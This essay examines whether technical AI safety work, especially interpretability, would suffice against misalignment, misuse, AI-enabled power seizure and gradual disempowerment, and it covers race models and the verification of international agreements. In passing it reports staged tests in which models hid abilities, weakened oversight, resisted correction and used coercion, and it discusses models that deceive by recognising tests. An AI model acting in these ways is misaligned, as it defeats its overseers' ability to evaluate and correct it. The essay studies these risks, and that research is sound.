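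Whether attackers can do this depends on companies and governments. Anthropic's classifiers add close to 5 percent to the cost of running some of its models, and no law requires a company to keep them. Amodei describes a prisoner's dilemma in which any company can save money by dropping its classifiers while the rest of the world bears the added risk. Some weak points are outside the AI industry. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied material containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

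### Seizing power without needing people

Amodei worries much more about governments and other large organisations that could use AI to take or hold power. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd and officials who will draw up lists of dissidents, and some of them refuse, delay or leak. Coup plotters face the same difficulty, because each officer wants to know the others will join before taking the risk. A ruler with enough obedient AI systems could do without most of these people.

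This danger increases as models become more obedient. A plotter could not trust a model with unpredictable aims, because it might expose the plot or fail at a critical moment. If interpretability tools could fully reveal the model's aims, the plotter could confirm in advance that it would comply, which is not possible with human accomplices.

Amodei describes four ways to use AI for this purpose. Armed drones could replace soldiers, surveillance systems could read a whole country's communications, and propaganda could adapt to each citizen over years of conversation. AI could also advise a ruler on strategy. The surveillance example shows how much existing law depends on a shortage of labour. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until now the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could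 have listened to them all. An AI system could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, because it combines advanced AI with autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. Next come democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, then AI companies, including his own. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and means of coercion, but some already have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

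Amodei doubts that it would be enough for rival AI systems to keep one another in check. He argues that an organisation can resist powerful AI only with AI of comparable power, and that the leader may be able to use each generation of models to build the next one faster, increasing its lead. This forecast could prove wrong if competitors keep matching one another's advances. His second argument, which is harder to answer, is that even if several powers balance each other, each could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself.

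Interpretability would help against a secret plot if outsiders could inspect the models. They might find that a model used across a government department was secretly loyal to one official. But the person who controls the model normally also controls inspections of it. Inspectors would need a legal right of access that the operator could not revoke, and someone would need the power to act on what they found.

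### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose control of its future without any terrorist or plotter, even if every AI system followed its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many separate decisions to use AI because it works better than people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees they will continue to. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

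In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labour. Companies produce coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. States also depend on people. A government that needs skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs guards from the population it rules.

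Culture also depends on people, so ideas that severely damaged their believers have tended to disappear when the believers' community failed. This limited how much harm any ideology could do. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could persist even after the community that held it fails.

The next step in the argument is that AI removes the dependence of governments and employers on human workers. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. If it does, most people would lose their main source of income, and strikes would lose their force. Governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages, and would need fewer recruits for the police and the army.

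Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can give less weight to what citizens want. This evidence is suggestive, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. The comparison gives more support to the claim that governments face less pressure from citizens they no longer depend on than to the claim that democracy would then collapse.

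People might see all this coming and want to stop it, but on this argument competition would make that difficult. A company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI systems decide. A country that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind a rival that does not. Each can choose to hold back, but those that do will lose business or influence to those that don't, much as a cautious AI developer may lose a race to a reckless one.

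Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded the government through taxes would depend on it for their living, and it would need them less. The companies would also have more money to spend on lobbying. Because the economy, the state and culture influence one another, losing control of one makes it harder to keep control of the others.

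In the milder outcome the authors describe, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Even if nobody dies at first, the authors count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity never recovers its prospects.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise AI labour, given its volume, speed and complexity. Fully understanding every model would make supervision easier, and their proposed remedies include requiring that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. But supervision would still take time and money, and a company could still gain by doing less of it. People could also confirm that each model was following its instructions, but the argument already assumes this.

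### Whether owners with loyal AI would stay in control

Critics of the paper see no reason why people who own loyal AI systems would lose control of them. If AI managers replaced a company's human managers and remained loyal to its shareholders, the shareholders would still receive the profits and could spend them as they please. The owners wouldn't need to coordinate to protect this arrangement. Each would have a selfish reason to reject any change that would take away their control, and could ask an AI adviser whether a proposed change would do so. The critics therefore expect power to end up with a small number of people, which they consider dangerous but different from humans losing power altogether.

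Kulveit and colleagues respond to part of this by citing Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argues that ownership does not preserve power during rapid technological growth. His example is England's landed aristocracy, which was powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owners of old assets can lose out to owners of new ones, but the entrepreneurs were also people, so it doesn't show that humans as a whole can lose power.

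In later discussion, a co-author added that ownership already gives people less control than it seems to, since shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing and many chief executives may not understand most of it either. The co-author expected the limits on legal rights for AI systems to be the first protection to fail. If AI systems could own property, profits would no longer have to reach a human owner.

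A defender of the paper illustrates the point about competition with two rival groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The defender expects A to win and its human members to lose control. The critics reply that B's AI can pursue power in exactly the same way as A's and consult people only about how to use what it gains. They think the condition therefore puts B at only a small, one-time disadvantage.

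The disagreement is largely about whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or keeps slowing its growth. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B start with equal resources, but only B keeps people in charge. If B loses 10 percent at the beginning and then grows as fast as A, it holds about 47 percent of the total from then on. If B instead grows at 15 percent a year while A grows at 20 percent, B's share falls to about 11 percent after 50 years. Neither side has evidence that would settle which case is closer to the truth, though a group whose people insist on approving decisions as they arise would probably keep growing more slowly.

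The objection is a good answer to the claim that all people will lose power. It is much less comforting for someone who owns little and whose work nobody needs. That person still has a vote, but the government no longer depends on their taxes or service. Critics who make the objection concede that it should not reassure an ordinary person.

Amodei comes close to the same conclusion. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the population as a whole being needed in the economy, and that the social contract may stop working if it no longer is. Wealth was already very concentrated when he wrote. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2 percent of annual US output in his day, a share that would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion.

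### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In the critique of interpretability discussed in the previous section, Segerie pointed out that nuclear weapons remain dangerous although physicists understand them thoroughly. The comparison holds for the risks in this section because a nuclear warhead does what its operator wants, and people fear what the operator might want. A government can't predict whether a rival will attack by learning more about fission, and neither side will disarm because it understands the physics better. Engineers have used better knowledge to build safer warheads and locks against unauthorised use, but they could not use it to remove the danger of an authorised launch.

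The comparison is much less informative about misalignment. A warhead has no aims, so physicists never had to find out whether one was deceiving them. They also needed to understand fission before they could build a bomb, whereas AI companies have built powerful models without understanding how the models work. The nuclear case shows that a technology can remain very dangerous even when people understand it, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the danger from AI comes from a lack of understanding, because that source of danger has no nuclear equivalent.

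AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how easily its materials can be controlled. Amodei quotes Bill Joy, a computer scientist who argued 25 years earlier that building nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, and that newer technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost, and no inspector can count the copies. Training the most advanced models requires large numbers of specialised chips, which is why Amodei considers export controls so effective. Governments can therefore restrict the training of advanced models somewhat as they restrict uranium enrichment, but these controls don't stop a model from spreading once someone publishes or steals it.

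Deterrence may also work less well. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, and the threat of retaliation depends on this. Amodei points out that a power might dominate another country through surveillance and propaganda without giving it a clear moment to respond. He also worries that advanced AI could weaken the nuclear deterrent, for example by locating submarines or attacking the satellites that detect launches.

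AI differs from nuclear weapons most in its ordinary use. A small number of states keep nuclear weapons and hope never to fire them, while companies earn money each time somebody uses AI. A state with a nuclear arsenal still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so nuclear weapons never threatened the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Oil is a better comparison for gradual disempowerment.

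### Adding up the risks

An invented example shows how much a technical success would reduce the total. Suppose that over some period the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is 10 percent, and the chances from misuse and from structural risk are 5 percent each. Assume also that the three are independent. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 minus the chance that none does:

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 18.8 percent.

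Now suppose interpretability cuts the risk from misalignment to 2 percent. The total becomes

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 11.6 percent.

This is a large gain. The total risk falls by 7.2 percentage points, slightly less than the 8-point reduction in misalignment risk, because in some futures without a misalignment catastrophe, one of the other catastrophes still happens. Removing misalignment entirely would still leave a total risk of 9.8 percent.

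The gain may not last if success changes how people behave. Companies that can read their models may put them to work sooner and in more important jobs. If faster deployment raises the risks from misuse and structural change to 8 percent each, the total is

1 − 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 17.1 percent.

Most of the improvement has gone. If the other two risks rose to about 9 percent each, all of it would have gone.

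Different starting figures would favour the claim that technical progress is enough. If misuse and structural risk were only 1 percent each, the same technical success would reduce the total from 11.8 percent to 4 percent. If interpretability also cut misuse from 5 percent to 3 percent, with structural risk unchanged at 5 percent, the total would be 9.7 percent instead of 11.6 percent. The arithmetic can't establish which figures are right, but anyone who accepts the claim has to believe either that the other risks are small or that technical progress reduces them too.

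The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They warn against combining these into one universal risk equation, since they may have different causes and need different safeguards. They also accept that the categories can interact. For example, a careless company might release a misaligned model and also let terrorists use it. If the same circumstances lead to all three catastrophes in the example, the risks overlap and the original total could be as low as 10 percent. If no two of them ever happen together, it is 20 percent. The range is 5 to 12 percent after the technical success, and 8 to 18 percent after the faster deployment. In all of these cases, the technical success lowers the total risk, and faster deployment reverses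 more than half of that reduction.

### Whether human and technical risks can be separated

The example treats misalignment as a technical problem and the other risks as human ones. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but they stress that most risks combine several causes. They mention an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit cleanly into one category. They treat competitive pressure and corporate indifference as amplifiers of every kind of risk instead of assigning them to one category.

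Jailbreaks show why technical and social risks are hard to separate. When a jailbroken model helps someone make a weapon, the harm comes from both that person's intent and the model's technical failure to refuse. A better classifier would reduce the harm without changing anyone's motives. But a company has to pay for the classifier and keep it running, and it may stop if its competitors do without one. Interpretability could make the classifier cheaper or more accurate, which would give the company less reason to drop it.

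Misalignment can also have human causes, such as a company cutting its testing short to keep up in a race. Amodei expects commercial competition to make it harder for companies to focus on autonomy risks, even as the science improves. Part of the 10 percent in the example is therefore an institutional problem, just as part of the misuse risk is an engineering problem.

Orders to seize power raise a harder problem, because a model that refuses them is safer in this respect than one that always obeys its operator. A developer could train a model to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Researchers could then use interpretability to check that the refusal was genuine and that the model made no secret exception for the company's chief executive. But someone would first have to define an unlawful seizure of power in terms that still allowed a government to defend itself against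 one. The refusal would also protect people only as long as the developer, or a government with authority over the developer, chose not to remove it through training.

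## Whether technical success would bring the institutions along

Even if interpretability did not directly remove misuse and structural risk, technical progress would still be enough if it led people and institutions to deal with those risks themselves. AI advisers that people have good reason to trust could warn them of social dangers and help them find solutions. Evidence from inside a dangerous model could end the dispute over whether it is dangerous. Rival companies or countries could enforce agreements by inspecting one another's models. Societies might manage the remaining risks through ordinary law and adaptation, as they have with earlier technologies.

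### Advice from trustworthy AI

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument have made a detailed case for AI advisers. One of them assumes that developers can build AI that is wise and loyal to a single person. Shareholders, board members and politicians, this critic argues, would then ask their AI what would happen under any proposed way of running a company or a government, and would reject any proposal that it predicted would cause people to lose all their power. If some organisations went wrong anyway, the advisers would tell everyone else, who could respond through the courts.

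Interpretability would give people grounds for trusting an AI adviser. Researchers could check whether the model favoured the company that built it or held back unwelcome forecasts. Most users could not check this themselves, so they would depend on an honest report from the company or from an independent inspector with access to the model.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that the plan overestimates how freely leaders act, because chief executives and prime ministers serve the needs of the organisations they lead, often without noticing, and receive money and status in return. The co-author also doubted that anyone is seriously trying to make AI loyal to individuals, and imagined an AI adviser that agrees the government needs massive reform, says the law forbids it to help destabilise a government, and offers mental health advice instead.

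Even an AI adviser that disclosed everything it knew would serve whoever consulted it. A factory owner's AI might correctly advise replacing the staff, while a worker's AI might correctly predict that the worker will lose income and can do little about it alone. The conflict between the owner and the worker would remain even though both advisers were honest and competent.

*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a comment on a forum for AI safety researchers, compares such advice to the reports of the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. Governments have had an expert consensus about the dire consequences of climate change, but their joint action still falls short of the problem. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that a warning would be enough, but less reason to doubt that advisers would help find solutions. A very capable AI could perhaps draft a treaty,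 estimate what each country would accept and revise the terms overnight, which a climate report cannot do. Governments would still have to sign the treaty and keep to it.

The comment also argues that AI advisers would be useless for helping people in politics until AI is good enough to disempower most people. "Useless" seems too strong, since even a mediocre adviser can explain a bill or find a harmful clause in a contract. But AI may become good at writing software before it can work out how to reform a state, because companies have more reason to build the first ability and it is harder to train a model on problems that nobody has solved.

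Competition could also leave people little time to ask for advice, just as it could push them out of other decisions. The critic who proposed advisers replies that people could let AI run the organisation and still occasionally ask whether they were losing control of it. That would protect an owner who could still reverse course after hearing the answer.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) mocks forecasts in which advanced AI removes everything wrong with human institutions and leaves only progress. One can argue for AI advisers without claiming this much. Good advice would help a board that was about to give up its power by mistake, but it would do much less for a citizen who already knows what is wrong and cannot change it alone.

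### Evidence from inside a model

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued against relying on a "smoking gun" inside a model. Amodei published his hope for one in the same month.

Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained an add-on that honestly reports what a model expects to happen. The model proposes an action, and the add-on predicts very bad consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. Nobody can see how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade the relevant people to take strong action, such as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiments supported the method extremely well. He expects the same reaction to a deception probe that gives suspicious readings. In his view, convincing evidence must rest at least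 partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Interpretability could help researchers find such behaviour. If they discovered a hidden aim, they could look for a situation in which the model acts on it in a plainly unacceptable way, then show people what it did. Greenblatt warns that researchers would have to be open about how hard they had searched, because with enough effort they might make any model look bad.

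Writing for policymakers already relies on evidence from models' behaviour. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington policy institute, Musheno describes staged tests in which models hid their abilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion. He adds that these results are not evidence that released models are malicious. Researchers disagree about what such tests show. Some critics think apparent deception may be role play, and others have linked apparent resistance to shutdown to model confusion. Greenblatt thinks evidence from models' internals could somewhat favour one interpretation over another, though he would not rest the main case on it.

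Good behaviour is even harder to interpret. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether a limited set of tests can ever show that a model is aligned if the model can pick up signs that it is being tested. A simple case shows the difficulty. Let A be the hypothesis that a model is aligned, and D the hypothesis that it is deceptive, always recognises a test, and then behaves exactly as an aligned model would. Any set of test results R is equally likely under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule

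P(D | R) ÷ P(A | R) = [P(R | D) ÷ P(R | A)] × [P(D) ÷ P(A)] = P(D) ÷ P(A).

If a model could recognise every test, passing a million of them would not change the odds that it is deceptive. A real model would probably fail to recognise some tests, and its behaviour on those would be informative. But the closer a model comes to recognising them all, the more its developer needs evidence from inside the model, which Greenblatt expects outsiders to reject. One reader of his essay concluded that anyone who accepts both points should think the situation "looks really rough".

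Greenblatt's claim is a prediction about people, and he reports no experiment to support it. People sometimes act on evidence they cannot judge, as when a patient agrees to surgery because of a scan that only a radiologist can read. However, doctors have compared many earlier scans with what surgeons found. Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence could be enough if the bad reasoning researchers read in a model also predicted its behaviour well. A detector with a long record of correct predictions might therefore become as persuasive as a medical scan, but the first really dangerous model could appear before any detector had such a record.

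Evidence from a model's internals can also be useful even if it doesn't persuade everyone. Employees who find it convincing can take extra precautions with the model, and researchers can use a good detector to test ways of removing misalignment. Another reader expects internal and behavioural methods to converge eventually, and so expects work on internal methods to be useful once models misbehave in obvious ways.

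Greenblatt's most promising suggestion is that people could agree in advance on what to do. A company could promise to withdraw any model that a specified scan flags, or sign a binding contract that amounts to a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Then nobody would have to be persuaded after the scan. But the company would have to accept the commitment before it knew what it would have to give up, and somebody would have to enforce it.

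### Rivals inspecting one another's models

If the United States and China agreed to slow down AI development, neither could be sure that the other was keeping its promises. Inspectors can check some promises without examining a model's internals, for example by monitoring how much computing power a country uses for training. But the two countries might also want to promise that their models have no hidden aims or will not help with certain attacks. Tests alone could not verify this if the models could detect them, so a reliable interpretability tool would let rivals make agreements they could not otherwise enforce.

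An inspector's interpretability tool would need access to the model's weights and internal activity. A developer has good reason to refuse, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats protecting both sides' secrets as a basic requirement. Its other basic requirement is proof that the inspected model is the one that matters, such as the one in use.

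Secure hardware could help with both. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot see or change what runs there. Inspectors could examine a model inside it while the chip computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters a single weight. The chip signs the hash with a private key. The inspectors can later ask for the hash of the model in use, and if the two hashes match, it is the model they examined.

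A matching hash shows only that two models are identical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers often change a model between outside evaluation and release, which would change the hash. A tamper-resistant record of every change could show that the released version differs only slightly from the inspected one. Even then, inspectors might have to scan the model again, because a little extra training can remove its refusals.

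Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative to secure chips, let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that, as of early 2025, the method still added an enormous amount of computation and did not keep a model's architecture secret. It regards secure hardware as more promising for international agreements. With secure hardware, two hostile countries would both have to trust the chips and whoever designed and made them.

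None of these methods would reveal a model that a country never declared. Suppose a country secretly builds one forbidden model. If inspectors have a 40 percent chance of getting access to it, and their tool then has a 90 percent chance of recognising it as forbidden, the chance of exposing the violation is the product of the two, or 36 percent. A perfect tool would raise that only to 40 percent, while doubling the chance of access to 80 percent would raise it to 72 percent. These figures are arbitrary, but when access is poor, even a complete account of every declared model adds little to the chance of exposing a secret one.

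The countries would also have to agree on a tool. If they publish how it works, each can check that the other has not rigged it, but each can also train its models to evade it. They would need to decide in advance what counts as a violation and what happens after one. Military AI is especially difficult because governments guard it most closely and have the most reason to fear it in a rival's hands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an earlier proposal, limited to civilian AI, was not designed to withstand evasion by a major state. Interpretability would let rivals verify more promises, but only if they first agreed to let inspectors in.

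### Ordinary law and adaptation

Societies have dealt with dangerous technologies before, mostly without anything like a complete account of how each would be used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, build on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms have to develop useful applications and reorganise their work around them. This would give institutions time to respond.

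They point out that companies in many industries, including American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and garment manufacturers, have competed by neglecting safety because much of the cost of an accident fell on other people. The companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear that cost. Regulators can do this through inspections, liability for harm, or labels that tell customers which products are safe.

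Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, did well. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had a worse safety record and fell behind, largely because it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. They think safety helped cause these differences in success, though these three companies and Tesla are a small sample.

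They also discuss social media as a case that went badly. Companies compete to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and regulators have been slow to act. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Showing that an algorithm harmed a society is much harder, and researchers still disagree about whether it did. Many structural harms from advanced AI would probably resemble the social media case, because they would come from the combined effect of many systems that each worked properly.

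Although Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about adaptation, they reject the idea of a technical fix. They call training models to refuse harmful requests "extremely brittle" and think this is unlikely to change, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model for the same persuasive email as a marketing department. The plan to combine that email with stolen personal details is only in the attacker's other software, so a researcher who could fully interpret the model still could not tell which request was criminal.

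The main defences against such an attack are therefore outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for dangerous materials. They also place the main defences against misalignment outside the model, though they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think people should keep a highly capable AI from acquiring much power, using measures such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. They count the ability to look inside a model as one of several advantages for defenders, and its value depends on how much developers invest in interpretability.

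Their optimism depends on large assumptions. They leave out military AI, where a government may want a more dangerous product than its rival's. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they expect control to be harder if they are wrong about persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the comparison with earlier technologies and calls for urgent progress on both governance and alignment. Past regulation also often came only after serious harm, which would be too late if the first disaster were irrecoverable.

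In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan separate the slow effects of AI on jobs from the risk of misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI. They also think that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access to the most capable models gains little time. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

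Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence from computer security. For years, programs that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited because they could run these programs on their own systems and fix the flaws they found. But in the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action might have reduced the damage.

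Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and protecting them requires money and planning from many bodies. American governments have been bad at this kind of work. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. This sounds less confident than Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*. There he answers the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

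The history shows that societies can adapt to dangerous technologies when their institutions work, so it gives little support to the claim that technical progress is enough.

### Sufficient or most urgent

Someone can think technical work is the most urgent need without thinking it would be enough. If misalignment is the largest single risk and few people know how to reduce it, another researcher or another million dollars may do the most good in technical work on misalignment. Even if that work succeeded, the other risks would still need attention.

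Many supporters of interpretability claim only that it is urgent. The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most enthusiastic about interpretability, black-box tests and governance research. They also wanted sensible regulation, and some worried more about inequality or the collapse of institutions than about a takeover by misaligned AI. Amodei also wants laws and export controls in addition to interpretability.

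Optimistic estimates can also sound broader than they are. In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told the research group AI Impacts that he was fairly hopeful. Bergal (2019), *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reports that he saw a 90 percent chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. AI Impacts' summary in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* calls the figure "extremely rough" and defines it more narrowly, as the chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those who were then most concerned about humanity's long-term future do nothing more. It does not cover misuse or harm short of extinction. Shah also expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they arose, which depends on developers' behavior as well as their knowledge.

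A few people do make the stronger claim about particular risks. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one writer called current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient", adding that nobody knows what to do even if they fully succeed. Another replied that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is exactly what would solve gradual disempowerment. The second writer was using "corrigibility" in a demanding sense, and it describes how an AI behaves. Interpretability could show whether a model was corrigible but would not make it so.

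A 2019 web forum exchange shows how easily people confuse noticing a problem with solving it. A sceptic complained that researchers had become too optimistic about interpretability. Another participant replied that if AI improved gradually and the first failure was not fatal, ordinary engineering would probably work, with interpretability as one of its most obvious tools. The sceptic asked about social media recommendation algorithms, which many people thought were damaging public debate. Companies kept using them because they had no technical solution and faced competition.

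The other participant answered that engineering lets people notice a fault before it becomes catastrophic. If they cannot repair it, they need enough social coordination to stop using the system, which includes building agreement that something is wrong. People had not reached such agreement about social media. The sceptic then accepted that optimism about noticing problems made more sense, and said the original complaint was about people who expected interpretability to solve alignment. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's main hope for interpretability, which begins with developers auditing a model for problems before release. If the model had learned the wrong thing, they would get another chance to train it properly.

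The participant who defended interpretability also described a case where they did not expect it to help. In this case, every AI sincerely tries to help its users, but the users are competing so hard that they give up everything they value except productivity. The participant predicted that most people who were optimistic about interpretability would agree that it would not help.

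## Mathematical models and an experiment on racing developers

Better interpretability would make safety work cheaper or more effective, but competing developers could respond by moving faster at the same level of risk. Economists and game theorists have worked out when this would happen in several simple models, and one team has had volunteers play such a race for money. The models can't be used to estimate how large the risk from AI is, because the researchers choose the input values. They can show which kinds of technical progress would still reduce risk when developers compete.

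### Trading safety for speed

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first formal models of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each of n developers has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that no disaster follows, and a disaster leaves every developer with nothing. A number e, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. At e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0.4 it is 40 percent as bad.

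If the developers know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At e = 1, the runner-up would give up all safety to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if s is no greater than Δ. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses s = 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

To find the average risk, the model draws each capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that differences in capability are large compared with the cost of full safety, so halving the cost of safety doubles μ. When μ is no greater than e, the average risk is

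1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)],

and a further term applies above that. With two developers and e = 1, the risk is 67 percent at μ = 1. If the cost of safety halves, it falls to 42 percent, and if the cost halves again it falls to 23 percent. So technical progress helps a good deal in this model. But for a given number of developers the risk depends only on the ratio μ/e, which means that halving e would help exactly as much as halving the cost of safety. More competitors make things worse. With five developers at μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 83 percent.

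Bova and colleagues propose to lower e through a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. If every developer pledged half, and valued those causes as highly as its own profits, e would fall by half. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the safety tax into a model where developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends Y on performance and X on safety, it gets

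performance p = B × Yᵇ and safety s = A × Xᵃ ÷ pᶿ.

Here s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 3 means a 75 percent chance of safety. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, with a and b both at 0.5. If θ is 0.5, the odds of safety rise by 19 percent, so a 75 percent chance of safety becomes about 78 percent. If θ is 2, the odds fall by 29 percent and the chance drops to about 68 percent. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for computing power improves safety if and only if θ is greater than a/b. If an interpretability advance brought θ below that level, cheaper computing power would improve safety instead of reducing it.

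The effect of a subsidy depends on its size and on who receives it. A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy, or one to a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals, can reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues define a careful developer as one that believes safety is expensive. A developer that believes safety is cheap sees less need to spend on it, which is a reason to worry about exaggerated claims that interpretability has been solved.

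### A race against a rising safety threshold

In both of these models, each developer chooses only once, but real companies can watch their rivals and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a response to recent public calls to slow AI development, studies two firms that can do this at any moment.

Each firm picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the fastest possible development. Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is what a firm gains in one period, such as a year, at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety work can support, rises at a constant speed g, more than 0 and less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard,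 stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Each extra unit of a firm's capability raises its profit by α, and each extra unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, a firm always develops at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other race while they are below the threshold and then follow it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait.

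The condition for pacing is easy to derive when the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Let the firms start level and exactly on the threshold, each earning 1 per year. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no danger, and the discounted total is

1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)].

If both race, profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. The total is

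1 ÷ [r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), or λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. With α − β = 0.10, pacing is better for both firms if the hazard is at least 0.05 a year at g = 0.5, or at least 0.01 a year at g = 0.9. Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms lose less by waiting for it.

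### Why racing can survive fast safety progress

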